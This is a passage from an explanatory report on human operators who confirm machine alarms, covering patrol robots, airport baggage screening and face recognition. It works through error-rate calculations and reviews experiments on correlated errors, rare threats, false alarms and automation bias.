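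Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, draw a stricter lesson from the 1985 analysis, that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. That comparison is less relevant to patrol, since one person can't watch a dozen dark warehouses without alarms. It is still a reason not to loosen a robot's threshold simply because someone will check its alarms. In the slides, Bishop allows more nuisance alarms where continuous assessment is available, but warns that too many could make the people assessing them complacent.

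Real operators may also adjust less than the theory recommends. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) reports that earlier research suggested people shift their criterion toward an automatic aid's verdict, but not far enough.

### When the robot and operator make the same mistakes

The serial rule always holds if the operator's error rates come from the alarms she receives. It can go wrong if someone measures those rates on a random set of clips and then multiplies them by the robot's, because this assumes that the operator and the robot make errors independently.

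The software's false alarms are the harmless scenes that it rated most like intruders, so many will also look like intruders to a person. The threats it flags may be the easy ones, such as a man standing in the open rather than crouching behind a pallet. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes this effect in medical testing, where a second test that tends to agree with the first detects more of the cases that the first flagged and fewer of those that it missed. An operator may therefore confirm more real threats, and more false alarms, than a test on random clips would predict.

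*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on language models that test computer systems for weaknesses, includes a simple way to calculate the damage. On some share of the first stage's errors, the second stage copies the first instead of judging for itself. If the operator copies the robot on a quarter of the false alarms and judges the rest as before, she confirms:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05 ≈ 29%

Guards then respond to 57 false alarms instead of 10, and precision drops from 46% to 13%. If the person confirming alarms repeated every first-stage error, she would remove no false alarms.

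The paper recommends making the second stage differ from the first in a way that matters, for example by using another kind of evidence. For a patrol robot, this could be a colour picture beside the infrared one, a list of who is on shift, or a microphone to ask the person's name. An operator who sees only the infrared image of a hot pipe has little reason to disagree with the software.

An experiment in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* (Elvers and Elrif, 1997) supports this advice. People watched a system for abnormal states with the help of an automatic alarm while doing a separate tracking task. The alarm used the same information as the person, partly different information or entirely different information. The more the information overlapped, the worse the person and alarm together were at telling normal states from abnormal ones. The alarm didn't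 always help more than it hurt, especially when the overlap was high, which Elvers and Elrif thought was closer to real life.

### Two reviewers

A site can also add a second reviewer and send guards only if both confirm the alarm. Two independent reviewers with the operator's rates would both confirm 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of flagged threats and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of false alarms.

If either may confirm, a threat is lost only when both dismiss it, which happens 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time, so they confirm 99% of flagged threats. They also confirm every false alarm that fools at least one of them, 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%. With the original robot:

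| Who must confirm | Flagged threats confirmed | False alarms confirmed | System recall | Dispatches to false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 5% | 85.5% | 10 |
| Both of two | 81% | 0.25% | 77% | 0.5 |
| Either of two | 99% | 9.75% | 94% | 19 |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 0.73% | 92% | 1.4 |

The EU AI Act's requirement for remote biometric identification follows the "both" rule, which misses more real matches but suits cases where acting on a wrong match is the main worry. An operator more worried about missed intruders would prefer "either". That rule takes more work, because the second reviewer has to check the 191 alarms that her colleague dismissed instead of only the 19 or so that her colleague confirmed.

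Adding a third reviewer to settle disagreements between the first two produces fewer false alarms and higher recall than a single reviewer does. The third reviewer looks at only about 21 alarms, but the first two must each judge all 209, and the guards have to wait for them.

These results depend on the reviewers making independent mistakes, but two people looking at the same grainy clip often won't. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that medical researchers commonly assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers typically don't report how the results of different tests depend on one another.

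*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives the correction. The chance that two tests are both positive is the product of their separate chances plus a covariance, a number that is positive when the tests tend to agree. Suppose the two reviewers' verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, halfway between independent and identical:

| Rule | Flagged threats confirmed | False alarms confirmed |
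|---|---|---|
| Both, independent | 81% | 0.25% |
| Both, correlation 0.5 | 85.5% | 2.6% |
| Either, independent | 99% | 9.75% |
| Either, correlation 0.5 | 94.5% | 7.4% |

Under "both", guards go to about five false alarms instead of 0.5. Under "either", the reviewers miss 5.5% of flagged threats instead of 1%. Each rule loses much of its benefit, but its drawback also shrinks. At a correlation of 1, adding the second reviewer doesn't change the results.

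Reviewers who tend to fail on different cases do better than independent ones under the "either" rule. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* makes this point about tests whose results are negatively correlated among people with the disease. A site might approach this by pairing a local guard who knows the staff with a remote specialist who knows the robot's camera, and hiding each one's verdict from the other.

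### Looking again

One operator can also supply several verdicts if the robot goes back for another look. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* uses a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test to combine these verdicts. The software keeps a running score for each region a drone visits and updates it whenever the operator judges evidence from that region.

The score starts at zero. After each verdict, the software adds the logarithm of a ratio: how likely that verdict is if there is a threat, divided by how likely it is if there isn't. With the operator's rates from the earlier example, the steps are:

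- "threat": ln(0.90 ÷ 0.05) ≈ +2.9
- "clear": ln(0.10 ÷ 0.95) ≈ −2.3

The score can't fall below zero, because weeks of "clear" verdicts would otherwise push it so low that detecting a new intruder would take many "threat" verdicts. The software declares a threat when the score reaches a threshold, which was 5 in the paper's simulation. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to reach.

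With these steps, two "threat" verdicts in a row are enough. If one "clear" comes between them, the operator has to report a threat once more. A single look catches 90% of threats and wrongly confirms 5% of harmless regions. Over four independent looks, this rule catches about 97% of threats that stay in place and declares a threat in about 0.7% of harmless regions. Requiring any two of three reviewers to report a threat gives the same rates as this rule, which needs only one operator.

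The score also affects where the drone goes next. If four regions all have a score of zero, each has a 25% chance of being visited next. A "threat" verdict for one region raises its chance to about 39%. The other regions can still be chosen, so the drone doesn't stop patrolling the rest of the site.

This drone sends the operator evidence from every visit, unlike a patrol robot that sends only alarms. She can therefore find threats that a detector would have missed, but she also has to look at far more harmless scenes. Much of the paper's mathematics is about how long she should spend on each scene.

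The operator's verdicts on the same region aren't fully independent, because she remembers what she thought last time. The model allows for this by adjusting the size of each step to her existing belief, but it can't correct for anything it leaves out, such as a mannequin that fools her on every visit. The paper tested the method only in simulations with four regions, in which the operator followed the assumed equations.

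Other rules for repeated looks can miss a real event when the evidence is intermittent. *A Two-Stage Cascade for Near-Real-Time Forest Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a satellite system that at first required a patch of forest to trigger an alert in several consecutive images. Gradual logging crossed the alert threshold in some images but not others, so the developers dropped the requirement. A security patrol that required consecutive sightings could likewise miss a thief who keeps stepping behind a lorry. A cumulative score works better because one "clear" verdict needn't erase the earlier evidence, but the thief must still stay long enough for another look.

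### When confirmation is worth its cost

Confirmation is worthwhile when:

harm of the false alarms removed > harm of the threats lost + harm of the delay

In the main example, the operator removes about 190 false alarms but misses 0.95 real threats on average. If we ignore delay, she does more good than harm as long as missing a threat is less than about 200 times as bad as sending guards to a false alarm.

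Suppose, using invented figures, that a wasted guard visit costs $50 and a missed burglary costs $20,000. The operator saves about $9,500 in guard visits but loses $19,000 in missed burglaries, so the site would do better to send a guard to every alarm. If each false alarm instead brings armed police, and the site puts the average harm of that at $500, the operator saves about $95,000, far more than the $19,000 lost. A real site would struggle to put a figure on the small chance that an officer shoots someone, but the example shows that whether an operator with given error rates is worth having can depend on the kind of response an alarm brings.

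The limit of 200 also depends on the base rate. If threats were ten times rarer, the operator would dismiss about the same number of false alarms and miss a tenth as many threats, so the limit would rise to about 2,000. At a site with frequent break-ins, the limit would be much lower.

*Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a chapter of a Sandia training course, includes the operator's check in the response time, so the delay from checking makes the condition harder to meet. If the check makes guards arrive too late for one in ten confirmed threats, the site loses another 0.86 of a threat, and the limit falls from 200 to about 105.

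In *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, hurrying the operator makes her less accurate because evidence builds up while she looks. With the paper's settings, an operator with no prior suspicion is right in about 83% of cases after 10 time units and 97% after 40. The best moment to stop looking depends on how quickly the intruder is moving and how long the doors will hold.

The site could also have the operator check only some alarms and send guards straight to the rest. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models this for computer networks with an analyst who recognises 90% of real attacks. When she has time to check 12% of alerts, 97.1% of attacks and 12.6% of harmless events lead to action. When she checks every alert, the figures fall to 88.5% and 0.7%. Both fall in proportion to the share she checks, so if she picks alarms at random, she loses the same number of real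 threats per false alarm removed whether she checks a few or all of them.

She can do better by choosing which alarms to check and which to dismiss. In the main example, one in 200 of the alarms she dismisses is real. If a missed threat is 500 times as bad as a false dispatch, she should dismiss a clip only when the chance of a threat is below about one in 500. A clip of a recognised cleaner might meet that threshold, while one of an empty aisle might not. The site can also send an unarmed guard as soon as the alarm sounds and require confirmation only before calling the police, so her check delays only the police response, which could do the most harm.

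## When people check a machine's alarms in experiments, what do they catch and what do they lose?

The calculations so far used invented error rates, with the operator confirming 90% of the real threats she saw and 5% of the false alarms. Researchers have measured how often people make mistakes in similar work, including airport inspectors and people who check face-recognition matches. In these studies, people rejected most of the machine's false alarms but also a tenth or more of its correct ones.

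### The same bags judged by inspectors and by software

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, collected 33,819 X-ray images of bags from airport checkpoints. More than 100 inspectors had already judged these bags in their normal work, clearing each one or rejecting it for a colleague to open. The researchers then ran a detection model on the same images and asked a screening expert to decide which judgments were correct.

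| | Bags with a prohibited item | Harmless bags |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector and model both rejected | 7,448 | 479 |
| Only the model rejected | 840 | 4,473 |
| Only the inspector rejected | 339 | 745 |
| Both cleared | 0 | 19,495 |
| Total | 8,627 | 25,192 |

Most "threats" in this table are power banks, which made up 82% of the inspectors' rejections. Knives, tools, alcohol, mercury and other rare items together made up less than 2%.

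Huang and colleagues don't apply the serial rule for recall to these counts, but the table has everything needed to do so. The model alone rejected 8,288 of the 8,627 bags with a prohibited item, a recall of 96.1%, and raised 4,952 false alarms. Suppose a bag is opened only if the inspector also rejected it:

recall = 7,448 ÷ 8,627 ≈ 86.3%

false alarms = 479, or 90% fewer

Precision rises from 63% to 94%, but the inspectors clear 840 prohibited items that the model had found. Together, the model and inspectors would find fewer prohibited items than the inspectors working alone, who had a recall of 90.3%. However, the inspectors would look at 13,240 images instead of 33,819 and open 479 harmless bags instead of 1,224.

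### How many false alarms per lost threat?

The inspectors' check removes 4,473 false alarms and loses 840 real detections, or 5.3 false alarms removed for each detection lost. If missing a threat is even ten times as bad as a false alarm, the check does more harm than good. But a quarter of these bags contained something prohibited, while a much smaller share of warehouse clips show an intruder.

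At a base rate of 0.1%, 100 of 100,000 bags would contain a prohibited item. With the same error rates, the model would flag 96 of those and about 19,600 harmless bags. After the inspectors' check, 86 real finds and about 1,900 false alarms would remain. The check would remove about 1,800 false alarms for each threat it lost, so it would be worthwhile unless a missed threat were more than 1,800 times as bad as a false alarm.

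The two calculations assume the same inspector skill and differ only in the mix of bags, so a ratio measured in a trial with many staged threats is a poor guide to the ratio on an ordinary night. The second calculation also assumes that inspectors would judge as well when almost every bag was harmless, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

### Errors that people and software share

If the inspectors and the model had made their mistakes independently, they would have agreed on far fewer false alarms:

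4,952 × 1,224 ÷ 25,192 ≈ 241

They agreed on 479, about twice as many. The inspectors wrongly rejected 9.7% of the harmless bags that the model had flagged, but only 3.7% of those it had cleared. Some harmless bags apparently look suspicious to both inspectors and the model, perhaps because they contain items such as hard drives, which have roughly the shape and density of a power bank.

A site that tested operators like these on randomly chosen harmless clips would expect them to remove 95% of false alarms. They would remove only 90% of the false alarms that actually reached them, so guards would go out to twice as many false alarms as planned.

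The table can't show whether the inspectors and the model tend to miss the same threats, because it records none that both missed. All 19,495 bags that both cleared count as harmless. Huang and colleagues don't say whether the expert examined every one of these bags and found nothing, or looked closely only at bags that the inspectors or the model had rejected. Finding nothing in all of them would be surprising, since the inspectors cleared about a tenth of the prohibited items that the model found.

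Inspectors caught 339 items that the model missed. If that was 90% of the model's misses, the same rate at which they caught the items it found, then neither caught roughly 38 more. Counting those would lower every recall figure here by less than half a percentage point. The number missed by both would be higher if the model and the inspectors tend to miss the same objects. That seems likely for rare objects, which the model wasn't good at detecting and inspectors seldom see.

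### The two rules that the researchers proposed

Huang and colleagues tested two ways of combining the model's and inspectors' verdicts. Under "Reject-priority", the model's rejections stand and inspectors look only at the bags it cleared, so a bag is opened if either rejects it. The reported recall is 100%, with 5,697 false alarms. Recall had to be 100% because the data include no item that both missed.

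"Clear-priority" is the serial arrangement, in which the model's clearances stand and inspectors review its rejections. The paper's counts give this rule a recall of 86.3%. The paper mistakenly reports 96.1%, the same as the model alone, which would mean that human review removed nine in ten false alarms without losing any detections. The reported figure treats the 840 items that inspectors had cleared as if they had been caught, although the rule as the paper describes it lets an inspector overturn the model's rejection.

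The mistake matters because Huang and colleagues give recall as one reason for recommending Clear-priority at parcel depots and rush-hour railway stations. A manager who read only the summary would think the second stage didn't reduce detection.

The time savings are also smaller than reported. Inspectors working alone spent 21.2 seconds per image. The paper reports 6.0 seconds for Clear-priority, but that figure counts each reviewed image twice. Dividing the total time by the number of bags gives 8.4 seconds, which is still a large saving.

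### What changes when the inspector can see the alarm

The inspectors in this study judged the bags at the checkpoint, before the model processed them, so they weren't reviewing alarms and the model can't have influenced them. The data are therefore good for measuring shared errors, but less good for predicting what would happen in a working system. There, the inspector would know that the software had flagged the bag, and probably where, and would learn that most flagged bags contained something.

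In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) asked 30 certified airport screeners and 30 students to look for guns and knives in 265 X-ray images, half of which contained a weapon. Half of each group had an automatic aid that could put a red frame on screen around the suspicious object or the whole bag, and they could switch it off. The aid flagged every bag with a weapon, but a quarter of its alarms were wrong, either because the bag was harmless or because the aid framed the wrong object in a bag that held a weapon.

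The paper reports skill (d′) and criterion rather than plain error rates. Converting each group's average gives approximate rates:

| | d′ | Weapon bags stopped | Harmless bags stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners without the aid | 2.29 | 76% | 6% |
| Screeners with the aid | 2.33 | 84% | 9% |
| Students without the aid | 1.15 | 48% | 11% |
| Students with the aid | 1.49 | 67% | 15% |

The aid made the students noticeably better at telling weapons from harmless objects. It hardly changed the screeners' skill, but it did make them readier to stop a bag, so they caught more weapons and stopped more harmless bags. (Chavaillaz and colleagues describe the shift as fewer bags stopped, but by their own formula and scores it is more.)

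If the airport inspectors in the larger study had seen the model's alarms and shifted by the same amount, they would have lost about 520 of the model's real finds instead of 840, and let through about 740 false alarms instead of 479. System recall would be 90%, roughly what the inspectors achieved alone. This is only an illustration, because it applies a shift measured in a laboratory search for guns to a search for power banks. But it suggests that the paper calculation overstates both how many false alarms a live check would remove and how many real finds it would lose.

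Some of the extra bags were stopped for the wrong reason. Participants had to click on the weapon before rejecting a bag. With the aid, the share of bags that screeners correctly stopped rose by about eight percentage points, but the share of weapons they correctly marked rose by only four, from 74% to 78%. At a checkpoint the difference hardly matters, because a colleague searches the whole bag. But in a car park, an operator who confirms an alarm because of the wrong man sends the guards after him.

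A misplaced highlight might also draw attention away from a real threat elsewhere in the picture. If a robot draws a box around a cleaner, for example, the operator might miss an intruder behind him.

### Following the alarm, or overruling it

The screeners who used the aid agreed with 76% of its alarms, while the students agreed with only 58%. Since 75% of the alarms were right, Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the screeners had a good sense of how reliable the aid was. The match doesn't prove this, because a screener could agree with about three-quarters of the alarms and still accept false ones and reject correct ones. The 76% also excludes three of the 15 screeners with access to the aid, who kept it switched off throughout.

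Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, varied the reliability of a simulated explosives detector used by 122 airport screeners. The detector added little when screeners did well without help, but one that was good at telling explosives from harmless material helped a lot when they did badly. How often screeners accepted an alarm depended on the detector's precision.

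Hügli and colleagues recommend giving operators clear instructions on how to respond when precision is below 50%. The patrol robots in the earlier examples had a precision of 4% to 8%, so an operator who learns only from experience how often the robot is right will learn to dismiss nearly every alarm. An instruction such as "send a guard unless you can name the person or the object" gives the operator a better basis for deciding than how often past alarms were correct.

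Airports can also take the decision away from the screener. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, studied two options that regulators and airport operators were then discussing. In the first, which the industry calls on-screen alarm resolution, the screener examines the highlighted area and may clear the bag. The second gives the machine more of the decision.

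An airport can let the machine decide because an unnecessary bag search takes a few minutes and annoys one passenger. A security site could do the same only if the first response is an unarmed guard rather than the police.

### Why better software leaves harder mistakes

Face recognition offers the clearest evidence that how hard the operator's job is depends on the machine. The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that the software declares a match. Raising the threshold lowers this rate.

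Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, took photographs of about 2,000 people and had four commercial algorithms compare almost nine million pairs. For each algorithm, they picked pairs of different people whose scores fell in one of three bands. An algorithm set to allow one false match in 1,000 comparisons would wrongly match a pair in the loosest band, but one set to allow only one in 10,000 would not. An algorithm would wrongly match a pair in the strictest band even if it were set to allow only one false match in 100,000.

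The researchers then showed these pairs to 801 untrained volunteers. Each volunteer saw 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine of different people and three of the same person, and rated them on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. Nobody told them what the algorithm had decided.

| Algorithm's false match rate | Different people judged "the same" | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
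| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 21% | 1.24 |

People with no training rejected about 79% of the false matches even in the strictest band, so the human check did useful work throughout. But they let through more than twice as many there as in the loosest band. (Edakoth and colleagues write in their discussion that detection "dropped by more than half", which doesn't fit their results. Detection fell from about 91% to 79%, while the reviewers' errors more than doubled.)

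This happens because raising the threshold removes the pairs that look only somewhat alike and keeps the near-doubles. If the software's similarity scores resemble human judgments, the remaining pairs are also the ones most likely to fool a human reviewer. The pairs in the strictest band were harder than those in a standard face-matching test, which gives a d′ of 1.64 to 1.75, even though people had helped select that test's pairs for difficulty.

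The stricter setting still leaves far fewer false matches after review, even though reviewers accept a larger share of the ones they see, so their higher error rate is not a reason to choose the looser setting. In a million comparisons between different people, an algorithm set to allow one false match in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers with these error rates would accept about 90 of them. Set to allow one in 100,000, it produces ten, and they would accept two or three.

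The same effect slightly strengthens the case for loosening the patrol robot's alarm threshold. In the earlier example, doing so sent guards to 30 false alarms instead of 10, assuming the operator confirmed 5% of false alarms at either setting. If the 400 extra alarms are less convincing and she confirms only 2% of them, guards are sent to 18 false alarms, though she still has to check all 400.

### True matches that reviewers rejected

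The volunteers recognised only 67% of the pairs that did show the same person. A system that acted only on matches a reviewer had accepted would lose the other third. The four algorithms missed at most 1% of true matches at these settings, so the human check would cause nearly all of the loss.

The experiment's design makes that figure look worse than it would in normal work. The researchers chose the lowest-scoring true pairs that still counted as matches, and they counted "I am not sure" as "different". Three-quarters of the pairs each volunteer saw showed different people, which may have led some to expect that answer. A site could recover part of the loss by passing "not sure" answers to a second reviewer instead of dismissing those alarms.

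The reviewers' results also varied by algorithm, although the four algorithms performed about equally well on their own. In the strictest band, the reported scores imply that reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from a third and 29% from the fourth. Edakoth and colleagues conclude that buyers should test how well people catch an algorithm's errors as well as how many it makes.

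That advice is sensible, but the ranking is uncertain because each algorithm contributed only three pairs to each band. About 200 people judged each algorithm's pairs, which makes the averages look precise, but one pair of unusually close lookalikes could still put an algorithm in last place. A robot buyer making the same comparison would need dozens of false alarms from each robot.

### Does practice help?

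An older study shows that human checking can go badly with a real system. Australian passport staff use face-recognition software to look for people who apply under a second name. The software searches the database for faces like the applicant's, and an officer checks whether any of the top results is the same person. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) recreated this task with real passport photographs, shown in lists of eight candidates. Half of the lists included an earlier photograph of the applicant.

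| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Half of the lists contained no match, so a person who always answered "not there" would have scored 50%, slightly better than the officers. The comparison is a little unfair to the officers, because that person would have caught no fraud, but it shows how small the benefit of such a check can be.

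The officers checked about 60 lists a day in their ordinary work and had been in the job for eight years on average, but neither seems to have made them more accurate. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85% and had no relation to length of service. Ordinary work may teach officers little because they seldom find out when they have wrongly cleared a fraudulent applicant. Robot operators who dismiss a real intruder have the same problem.

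The examiners did much better, mainly because they chose a wrong face less often. They were about as likely as everyone else to answer "not there" when the right face was in the list. If the same were true of intruder alarms, employing experts would prevent more guard visits to innocent people than dismissals of real threats. Seven people are too few to be confident of that, and White and colleagues couldn't tell whether training, feedback from colleagues or natural ability explained the difference. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* uses the same passport task to examine which staff should do these checks and how to select them.

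White and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the size of the database. The software searched more than a million faces, so it could nearly always find several that looked like the applicant. In an earlier experiment, where people had picked the lookalikes from a much smaller set, participants made errors on about 30% of the line-ups. The photographs of adults were also almost ten years apart on average, which made the task harder. The software predates most of the recent progress in face recognition, so these error rates aren't a guide to current systems. But the newer results from the four commercial algorithms suggest that the basic problem remains.

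### When the software's answer is on the screen

Neither face experiment showed people the software's decision on a particular pair, although the passport candidates were obviously there because the software had picked them. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), participants did see a simulated face-recognition system's decision when judging whether two photographs showed the same person. This improved their accuracy, but they consistently did worse than the system would have done alone.

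Participants overruled many of the system's correct answers and often failed to correct its mistakes. This was true even when the system made mistakes only on easy pairs, which more than 89% of people had judged correctly. Those participants were able to catch the errors but accepted them anyway. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, 2024) found a similar mixture of help and bias when impostors were rare.

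A person who is less accurate overall than the machine can still be useful as a second stage, because overall accuracy counts misses and false alarms equally. The airport inspectors missed more prohibited items than the model did, yet they would have removed 90% of its false alarms. But the result undermines the idea that an operator will correct any obvious mistake the machine makes.

One remedy is to ask for the operator's judgement before showing her the machine's. She will know there is an alarm, but the control room can hide the robot's label and certainty score until she has answered. She might then describe a "man with a long object" before learning that the software labelled it a rifle. This adds a few seconds, and no experiment described here tested it on patrol alarms.

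### From photographs to a patrol camera

Most of these experiments gave people better pictures than a robot would. The 801 volunteers, for example, compared evenly lit, front-facing portraits. Even with such pictures, people are wrong up to 20% of the time, according to *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, and they do worse when hurried.

*Peepers & Pixels* (2025) cites forensic guidance that face-recognition systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes. Most people's eyes are about six centimetres apart, so a camera that records 1,920 pixels across a 90-degree view would reach 64 pixels only if the face were within about a metre. At ten metres, it would put about six pixels between the eyes, which would not give the software or the operator much to compare. A zoom lens helps if it is already pointing at the right place.

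The face results apply most directly to a robot that checks faces against a list of banned visitors. The more common alarm is for a person in the building at night, and the operator must then judge whether that person is allowed to be there. Neither the baggage studies nor the face studies tested that judgment. Checking a staff list or speaking to the person through the robot's loudspeaker would probably improve the operator's accuracy more than a sharper image would, but none of these experiments gave people any such way to check.

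The laboratory tasks were also easier because a bag or a photograph stays still, and the participants had about 20 seconds or more for each one. An operator may have only a shaky two-second clip of somebody walking out of the frame. But she can have the robot follow him and look again, which the screener with a single X-ray image can't do. Her error rates could be higher or lower than the inspectors', so a site would have to measure them on its own robot's alarms.

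## How do rare threats and frequent false alarms change the operator?

The people in these experiments saw threats often. A quarter of the airport bags held a prohibited item, and half of the images in the gun and knife search showed a weapon. A patrol operator might see one real threat in 22 alarms, as in the main theoretical example, or go for months without seeing one.

In that example, the operator's error rates also stayed the same regardless of what had happened earlier in the shift. Real operators' error rates change with how rare threats are, how often the machine has been wrong, how much they rely on it and perhaps how tired they are.

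### Rare threats

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by varying how many images contained a target. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, gives their results:

| Images that contained a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
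| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

One explanation is that people who seldom find a target stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report one. Eye-tracking supports the idea that they stop sooner. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage-search research, people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. They also answer "absent" faster and raise fewer false alarms.

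Some errors come from habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who repeatedly press the "absent" key may press it again before they have taken in the image. An undo button would help an operator who has just dismissed an alarm this way, but Kunar reports that the prevalence effect remains after people have corrected such slips.

Stopping the search early should matter less on patrol if the robot has already marked where to look. Requiring more evidence before confirming an alarm could matter just as much, because the operator still has to decide whether the marked man is an intruder.

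Some of this caution is reasonable. To do the least harm, an operator should confirm an alarm when the clip is more typical of a threat than of a false alarm by at least this factor:

(false alarms ÷ real threats) × (harm of a false dispatch ÷ harm of a missed threat)

The operator should send a guard when a clip looks more typical of a threat than of a false alarm by at least a certain factor. If missing a threat and sending a guard to a false alarm are equally bad, that factor is 9 when one image in ten shows a target and 99 when one in a hundred does. But the two errors are seldom equally bad. The original robot raises about 21 false alarms for each real threat, so if a missed threat is 500 times as bad as a false dispatch, the factor is only 21/500, or about 0.04. The operator should then send a guard even when the clip looks 20 times more typical of a false alarm. It is a mistake for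 her to become stricter because threats are rare without also considering how much worse it is to miss one.

Rarity also weakens the case for loosening the robot's alarm threshold. In the earlier example, loosening it reduced the share of real threats from one in 22 alarms to one in about 62. If we interpolate between the table's figures on a logarithmic scale, the operator would miss about 21% of the threats flagged by the original robot and 27% of those flagged by the loosened one. System recall would fall from about 75% to 72%, so the site would review three times as many alarms and catch slightly fewer intruders. These rates come from a laboratory search task, so the exact figures mean little for a warehouse. But a site shouldn't assume that an operator will catch the same share of threats when more of her alarms are false.

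Professional training doesn't seem to stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports this effect in trained radiologists and US transportation security officers. In a study that Kunar describes, researchers slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into a clinic's normal work, and trained readers missed the cancer 30% of the time. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, but without a comparison at higher prevalence, so it is hard to say how much of that figure is due to rarity.

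### Frequent false alarms

Guards at Y-12 ignored a real alarm after many false ones. Experiments on this "cry wolf" effect give a less consistent picture.

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 adults, recruited through a university, to find mines in sonar images of the seabed. Software drew a rectangle around anything it took for a mine. Each person used it at two settings, which were equally accurate overall but made different mistakes:

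| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mines marked, out of 50 | 39 | 45 |
| False alarms, in 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Precision | 87% | 79% |

The researchers told half of the participants which setting was in use and how many false alarms to expect. The others had to work it out for themselves.

At the setting with more false alarms, participants who had not been told were slightly more inclined to report a mine, and those who had been told hardly changed. If they had reacted as the Y-12 guards did, they would have reported fewer mines. Neither group responded more slowly, and trust in the software was about the same at both settings.

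This is probably because the software was still right about 80% of the time. Half of the images contained a mine, so doubling the false alarms barely reduced its precision. At a site where 95% of alarms are false, operators would have far more reason to stop believing them.

The comparison between the two groups may be flawed. The instructions, as printed, told informed participants that the software might detect fewer mines at the setting with more false alarms, when it actually detected more. This may be just a misprint, but if participants heard it, it could explain why they didn't become more willing to report mines.

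Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, found something closer to the cry-wolf effect. They showed drivers short dashcam clips and asked them to respond to hazards as fast as possible. In the first experiment, every clip had a hazard and no warning beep was false. A beep half a second before the hazard made drivers respond about 0.4 seconds sooner.

In the second experiment, only half of the clips had a hazard. Of the 100 beeps, 20 were false for one group of drivers and 50 for the other. The beeps no longer made either group faster or more accurate at detecting hazards.

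This could mean that drivers learned to ignore the beeps, but the second experiment also made hazards less common. Drivers were also already right on more than 90% of hazard clips, so a warning could not improve their accuracy much. Song and Wolfe also cite driving-simulator studies in which drivers followed warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates. They suggest that those drivers may not have heard enough false alarms to stop relying on the system, since they heard eight or fewer in a session.

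An operator's trust may depend on what causes false alarms as well as how many there are. Song and Wolfe report that drivers are more forgiving of a warning if they can see why the system gave it, even when no danger follows. A patrol operator may likewise keep trusting a robot that stops for foxes but lose trust in one that reports intruders in an empty aisle. If so, showing the operator a clip of what set off the alarm could slow the loss of trust, even if the number of false alarms stays the same.

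### Following the machine's verdict

Operators can also trust a machine too much. They may accept its false alarms, or overlook a threat because the software marked something else.

Kunar tested both errors with students whom she had trained to find cancers in mammograms. In each condition, they judged 1,000 images, 100 of which contained a cancer. Software cues, drawn as red boxes, correctly marked 60 of the cancers. Another 20 images with cancer had a box in the wrong place, and the remaining 20 had no box. Boxes also appeared on 225 of the 900 healthy images.

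Only one box in five therefore marked a cancer, but the participants didn't learn to ignore the boxes. When the box appeared with the image in the second experiment, they missed just 6% of the cancers it marked. But false boxes made them report more cancers in healthy images, and the reported averages imply that they missed about 40% or more of the cancers that the software had failed to mark.

A patrol operator sees only clips that the robot has flagged as threats, so an operator who always defers to the robot confirms every alarm. This protects recall but lets through more false alarms. The errors with unmarked cancers are most relevant when a flagged clip contains a threat the robot did not detect, such as an intruder behind the cleaner it marked.

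Kunar also varied when the box appeared:

| When participants saw the box | Cancers missed |
|---|---|
| Together with the image, first experiment | 26% |
| After their own answer, if they asked for it, first experiment | 32% |
| Together with the image, second experiment | 29% |
| Always after their own answer, second experiment | 21% |

Participants missed 21% of cancers when they always saw the box after giving their own answer, and 32% when they could choose whether to see it. They judged the image themselves first in both cases, so an independent first judgement can't explain the difference. The difference probably arose because participants who had the choice asked for the box on only 34% of the images. Comparing the 21% with the 29% miss rate is a better test of independence, because the same people saw every box in both conditions and only the timing changed.

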